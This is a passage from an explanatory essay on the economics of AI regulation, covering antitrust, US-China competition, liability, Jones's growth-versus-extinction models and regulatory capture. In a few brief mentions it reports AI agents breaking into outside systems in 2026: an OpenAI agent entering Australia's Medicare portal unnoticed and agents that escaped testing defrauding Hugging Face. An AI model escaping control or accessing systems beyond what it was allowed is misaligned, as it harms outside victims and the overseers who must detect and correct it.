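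The accord is better than nothing, since its commitment to stop models from entering outside systems directly addresses that summer's break-ins. But it leaves out the pace of development, which Amodei had called for the industry to coordinate 17 days before he and his main rivals signed it.

### Is it legal for rivals to slow down together?

An agreement on pace may have been left out because it could be illegal. American antitrust law is especially strict about agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and it can also apply to research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled.

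Courts judge some kinds of cooperation more leniently, under a "rule of reason" that weighs the effects on competition. Gan notes that the Justice Department applies this test to joint research ventures and standard-setting that qualify under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Shared safety tests would qualify fairly easily, but an agreement to do less capability research would not, because its purpose is to restrain competition.

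An agreement among developers to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and said that argument was one for Congress. Developers who defended their agreement by saying that racing was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

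Congress would therefore have to pass an exemption. To be useful, it would have to cover agreements on the pace of capability research above some defined level, and the exchange of information needed to check compliance. It should exclude prices, wages and the division of customers, and a government body should approve each agreement and be able to end it. Gan argues that a limit on research differs from a limit on output, because in the model the freed computing power goes to customers. But the model doesn't include prices or demand, so it can't show that such an exemption would be harmless.

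The government could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself. Companies that obey a speed limit aren't conspiring, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for one.

### What if developers abroad don't slow down?

An American speed limit would not bind Chinese developers. Trump gave this as his reason for abandoning the signing of an AI order in May 2026, saying that the US was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The order he signed in June lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). Amodei shares part of the worry, and Willison quotes him warning of authoritarian governments with "AI models that are more powerful than those built by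 the US".

The objection is strongest against a long slowdown. If American developers were six months ahead, a common rule could delay them all by three months and they would still be three months ahead. A country with such a lead can give up part of it for some safety, as the leading team can in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. But a rule that added years to development, as Gan's does, would use up any plausible lead unless China slowed down too.

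Supporters of an agreement reply that China faces the same danger. An AI agent that escaped from a developer in either the United States or China could shut down a hospital in the other country. But, like the developers in Tan's model, a government will hold back because of a shared danger only if it thinks its rival might wait.

A leader could also offer its rival some of its technology in exchange for leaving the race. Jensen and colleagues describe a model of this bargain by Stafford and Trager, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The bargain works only when the rival isn't too close behind. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Trump also opposes sharing America's technological lead with China, so this bargain seems unlikely.

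The US and Chinese governments have settled for talks. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a separate channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

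By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He did not mention any limit on development, and experts told VOA that they did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance.

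Even the incident channel depends on rules that neither government can assume will be in place. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. Companies must also notice the incidents. OpenAI did not discover until August that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal in June, so a hotline between the two governments would have carried that warning about two months late.

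## When could intervention do more harm than the failure it corrects?

If a country limited the pace of AI development and foreign developers ignored the limit, it could lose its lead without making anyone safer. Intervention could also do harm at home. Developers don't bear all the harm their systems cause, but most of the benefit also goes to others. A government that corrected only for the harm could stop work that would leave society much better off.

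### Who gets the gains from an invention?

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated how much of the gain from new technology goes to the companies that introduce it. If an innovator keeps the gain from a cheaper way of making something, its profits rise with productivity. If competitors copy the method, prices fall and customers get the gain instead. Nordhaus modeled this relationship, applied the model to data on American nonfarm businesses, and concluded that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the gain.

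The 2004 version of his study put the fraction at about 2.2% for the years 1948 to 2001. Innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and competition then reduced their share by about 20% a year. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent gain of $1 a year is worth $10 today, while seven cents a year, shrinking by 20% annually, is worth about 23 cents, or 2.3% of the total. The 2.2% figure is an average across many industries and half a century. Few companies can build frontier models, so a developer might keep more, but most of the gain would probably still go to other people.

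Suppose a developer could build either of two systems. Each would cost $1 billion to build and bring $100 billion of benefits, of which the developer would collect 5%. The useful system would do $10 billion of expected harm to outsiders, so society would gain $89 billion from it. The dangerous one would do $150 billion of expected harm, so society would lose $51 billion.

| Policy | Developer's result, useful system | Developer's result, dangerous system | Built | Result for society |
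|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for harm | gains $4 billion | gains $4 billion | Both | gains $38 billion |
| Full charge for harm | loses $6 billion | loses $146 billion | Neither | $0 |
| Full charge, plus a $20 billion subsidy for each system | gains $14 billion | loses $126 billion | Useful one only | gains $89 billion |

Charging for harm without changing anything else is worse here than doing nothing, because it stops both the useful system and the dangerous one.

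The reply is that governments can charge for harm and reward benefits separately, as Weil proposed with his grants and prizes. The subsidy doesn't have to be accurate either, because any amount between $6 billion and $146 billion would get the useful system built and keep the dangerous one off the market. As before, the weakness is that a legislature might pass the charge without the subsidy.

Uncaptured benefits also don't justify skipping cheap precautions. If $100 million of testing would halve the harm from the useful system, the tests are worthwhile for society no matter how little of the benefit the developer keeps. Negligence law works well in this case. A developer that ran the tests would owe nothing for the remaining $5 billion of harm, so it would go ahead and clear $3.9 billion. But as with the boiler, negligence law would also let a careful developer go ahead with the dangerous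 system.

Some evidence suggests that liability discourages invention. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, examines when caution about AI is worthwhile. The 2024 version cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. We can't tell from this fall whether society lost, because some of the missing implants might have injured people.

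Dean Ball, who proposed the voluntary private regulators described earlier, points to the American insurance crisis of the 1980s, when makers of vaccines and aircraft, among many others, found liability insurance unaffordable or impossible to buy. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in injury lawsuits reaches the victims.

Ball also compares AI to electricity and the telephone. Nobody can sue a phone company because a swindler used its lines, and he thinks making developers pay for every misuse of intelligence would be close to holding them liable for the harms of civilisation itself. The comparison is weaker where a model supplies the criminal's expertise, or where a developer could easily have blocked the request. Ball accepts that a developer should face liability if its model escaped from a test and defrauded strangers, much like what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.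 He also says any sound system must make developers bear a meaningful part of the harm.

### How much danger is progress worth?

A government that could make developers count every benefit and every harm might still choose to accept a serious risk of disaster. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how large a chance of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. The figures that follow come from the working paper (Jones, 2023).

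In the simpler of his two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Another year is worth the risk as long as

*v(c)* ≤ *g/δ*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v(c)* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today, since people there treat a year of life as worth roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. Here *g/δ* is 10, so society should use the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10.

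How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, which economists call log utility, then *v* is 6 + ln *c*, with today's consumption set at 1. It reaches 10 after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. In Jones's main alternative, wellbeing has a ceiling and *v* is 7*c* − 1. It then reaches 10 after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk were 2%, *g/δ* would be 5, below today's *v* of 6, and society should never start.

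In Jones's second model, society takes a single, one-time risk when it adopts AI. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Utility is logarithmic when γ is 1, and wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is higher.

| γ | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite consumption | For 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
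| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies little risk of catastrophe, but longer lives justify much more because the added years offset the possible loss of life. In the surveys Gan cited, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5% to 10%. With a γ of 2, that risk is too high to accept for 10% growth alone, but easily acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and heart disease therefore has a serious reason to object to a long slowdown.

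In the model, society can only take the risk or refuse it. Jones acknowledges that he left out safety spending and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. He has since written a paper, listed in his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), on how much to spend on reducing the risk.

His own figures imply that society discounts the future by 2% a year, so a one-year delay would lose at most about 2% of the value of a future with AI. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by two percentage points. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online extension of the model, considers pauses directly. Its author found a coding error in August 2025, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

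Even if the acceptable risk is high, a company won't necessarily choose the right level of risk. The decision-maker in Jones's model counts everyone's deaths and gains, but a developer does not.

### Does waiting teach us anything?

Delay is more useful if society learns something in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which many industries can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In their worked example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster. If so, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the technology at that point can't switch back. If no disaster has happened after 20 years, the chance that one is still to come falls to about 8%, and after 40 years it falls to 3%.

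An industry should switch once the extra output from switching in a given year exceeds that year's expected loss from a disaster that leaves it stuck. Industries where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and the last industry should switch after about 40 years.

If the new technology improves faster, the wait grows to almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage, and the damage keeps growing in the industries that are stuck. At the example's discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year is worth about $71 today. If it grows by 3.8%, it is worth $500. Because the answer is so sensitive to the growth rate, a government can't use it to decide how many years to wait, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

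Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax set separately for each industry would correct this. A uniform tax would slow every industry but couldn't change the order in which they adopt, so the most dangerous one might still adopt first if its owners had little to lose. A government that can't set separate taxes could let the safer industries adopt freely and make the others wait.

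The case for waiting assumes that people learn about a technology's harms just as fast when nobody uses it as when everybody does. Gans objects that many harms don't show up in a laboratory. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains that misinformation, damage to education and the replacement of workers are all hard to assess without real use. If people learn about harm only by using AI, delay postpones that learning as well as the benefits.

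An invented example shows how both sides can be right. If everyone used a system, it would bring $100 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but there is a 35% chance that it would also do $300 billion of harm in each. The expected net loss is therefore $5 billion a period. The table shows the expected gain to society over both periods, in billions of dollars, under two assumptions about how the harm is discovered. Under the first, the chance of discovering it in time for the second period equals the share of people who use the system in the first period. Under the second, a laboratory has a 50% chance of finding it, however many people use the system.

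| Use in the first period | Learn from use, can withdraw | Learn from use, cannot withdraw | Learn in the lab, can withdraw | Learn in the lab, cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Half | 27.5 | 10 | 27.5 | 10 |
| Everybody | 60 | −10 | 25 | −10 |

If people learn from using the system and can withdraw it, immediate release to everyone is best, even though it is expected to lose money in the first period. If they learn from use but can't withdraw it, a partial release is better. If the learning happens in the laboratory, society should wait. Jones's model includes no learning, so his advice depends only on the value placed on wealth and long life.

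The 2026 break-ins fit Gans's view fairly well. They exposed a danger while the losses were still small, and developers then changed their practices. But nobody can learn from an incident until someone notices it, and the intrusion in Australia went unnoticed at first.

Gans's argument fails for a disaster that society doesn't survive. It also supports wide use of existing systems more than it supports a race to build stronger ones. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than unlimited release. This is close to the two-stage rule of Guerreiro and colleagues. In another paper, Gans finds that liability and other measures that apply after the harm do better than advance restrictions "in many scenarios".

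### Regulators can fail too

Supporters of "permissionless innovation" think people should be free to try new technology without asking permission first, and the law should deal with any harm afterwards. Much of their case is about what regulators do in practice.

Companies often influence the agency that is meant to restrain them, a problem known as regulatory capture. Capture can happen without corruption, because officials who know less than the developers they supervise will tend to defer to them. Ball thinks technology companies have seldom sought rules to keep out competitors, and he worries more about professions that AI might replace. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lobby a single AI regulator to hold the technology back. He cites a Nevada bill that would require a licensed professional to review an AI system's work.

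A narrow law would reduce the danger of capture. If an agency could act only on weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, lawyers would gain little by lobbying it. But a narrow law wouldn't protect the agency from the developers. OpenAI supported the liability shield in Illinois, and Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would limit the government's power to block its models. Regulators funded by grants or fees, including the private ones Ball prefers, could also be captured.

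Compliance also has fixed costs, which hurt small companies most. If audits and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a developer with $65 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. A startup with $30 million couldn't afford it. California largely avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers from most of its requirements.

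Exempting small developers from regulation would leave those with few assets under little outside pressure to be careful, because liability deters them least. A better approach might be to apply a few basic duties to everyone who builds a sufficiently dangerous system and subsidise the tests for those that can't afford them. It is unclear whether having fewer developers would increase or reduce the danger, since models of the AI race give conflicting results.

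Ball objects to defining the frontier by computing power because the definition soon goes out of date. Suppose the computing power for a training run costs $100 million today and the price halves every two years. In ten years the same run would cost about $3 million, and a rule meant for the largest companies would cover small ones. A fixed threshold can also miss powerful new systems. Ball says many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would regulate the company instead, including its security and its internal use of models.

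Legislators could limit the damage from outdated rules by giving them an expiry date, though supporters of a good rule would then have to persuade legislators to renew it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, accept that governments may stifle innovation or lock in bad rules if they act too early. But governments that wait may lose the chance to act. Winter and Bullock recommend building the capacity to govern AI now, before anyone knows which rules it will need. Hiring experts and collecting incident reports would be useful under almost any later policy, and neither stops a developer from releasing anything.

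Regulatory capacity costs money, and Ball doubts that Congress would provide enough. The bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips has lacked funds and modern computers despite support from both parties. A levy on developers could pay for a regulator, but the regulator would then depend on the companies it supervised.

The most serious worry about regulators' power is that a government could use it for purposes other than safety. In 2026 the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation usually reserved for companies like Huawei, according to an interview with Ball in Persuasion. The dispute raised questions such as whether the military should use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction.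 The litigation also reached an appeals court in Washington.

Dean Ball wrote much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works for OpenAI, so he has inside knowledge but also an interest in the outcome. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he warns against a government monopoly of frontier AI and criticises officials for imposing export controls on the most advanced models "with about 90 minutes' notice". A government with the power to approve every new system would have more leverage over any company that refused its other demands.

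But neither action needed a new AI safety law. Governments already have broad powers over national security and their own purchases, and rejecting a safety regulator wouldn't remove those powers. A statute could define the harms that justify an order, make the government prove its case and send disputes to court quickly. Anthropic has proposed that a judge approve orders in advance. Whether that is better than a hearing afterwards depends on how fast the danger could spread.

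### Which facts would favour each side?

A regulator that reviews new systems can miss a dangerous one or wrongly block a safe one. Let *p* be the share of systems that are dangerous, *H* the harm each would do and *t* the share of them that the regulator stops. Let *B* be the value of a safe system and *f* the share of safe systems that it blocks. Leaving aside the cost of the reviews, the regulator does more good than harm if

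*ptH* > (1 − *p*)*fB*

Suppose a dangerous system would do $500 billion of harm, a safe one is worth $20 billion, and the regulator stops 80% of the dangerous ones. If one system in 50 is dangerous, the regulator could wrongly block up to about 41% of the safe ones and still leave society better off. If only one in 500 is dangerous, the regulator does net harm once it blocks more than about 4% of the safe ones.

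Mistakes do less harm if they only delay a safe system. In the early-release example, three months of earlier access could be worth $5 billion to the developer and its customers together. If one system in 50 is dangerous, a three-month review that stops 80% of dangerous systems would be worthwhile even if it delayed every safe one. If only one in 500 is dangerous, the same review would do net harm if it delayed more than 16% of safe systems.

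| | Would favour intervention | Would favour leaving developers free |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Tests and near misses suggest that even one system in a few hundred could cause a disaster | Wide use brings only ordinary accidents, which courts and insurers can handle |
| Reversibility | Models spread as downloads, or do their damage before anyone can react | Developers can withdraw a system quickly and repair the damage |
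| Regulators' competence | They find dangers that developers missed and seldom block safe systems | Their decisions are little better than chance, or follow lobbying and politics |

These facts can differ between systems. A chatbot that handles refunds belongs mostly in the right-hand column and a downloadable model that can help design a pathogen mostly in the left, regardless of one's opinion of regulators.

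Mistaken restrictions are often easier to reverse than mistaken releases, because a regulator can later approve what it wrongly blocked. But a later approval can't help a patient who died waiting for a treatment. Bad rules can also last for decades, as Weil thinks those on American nuclear power have.
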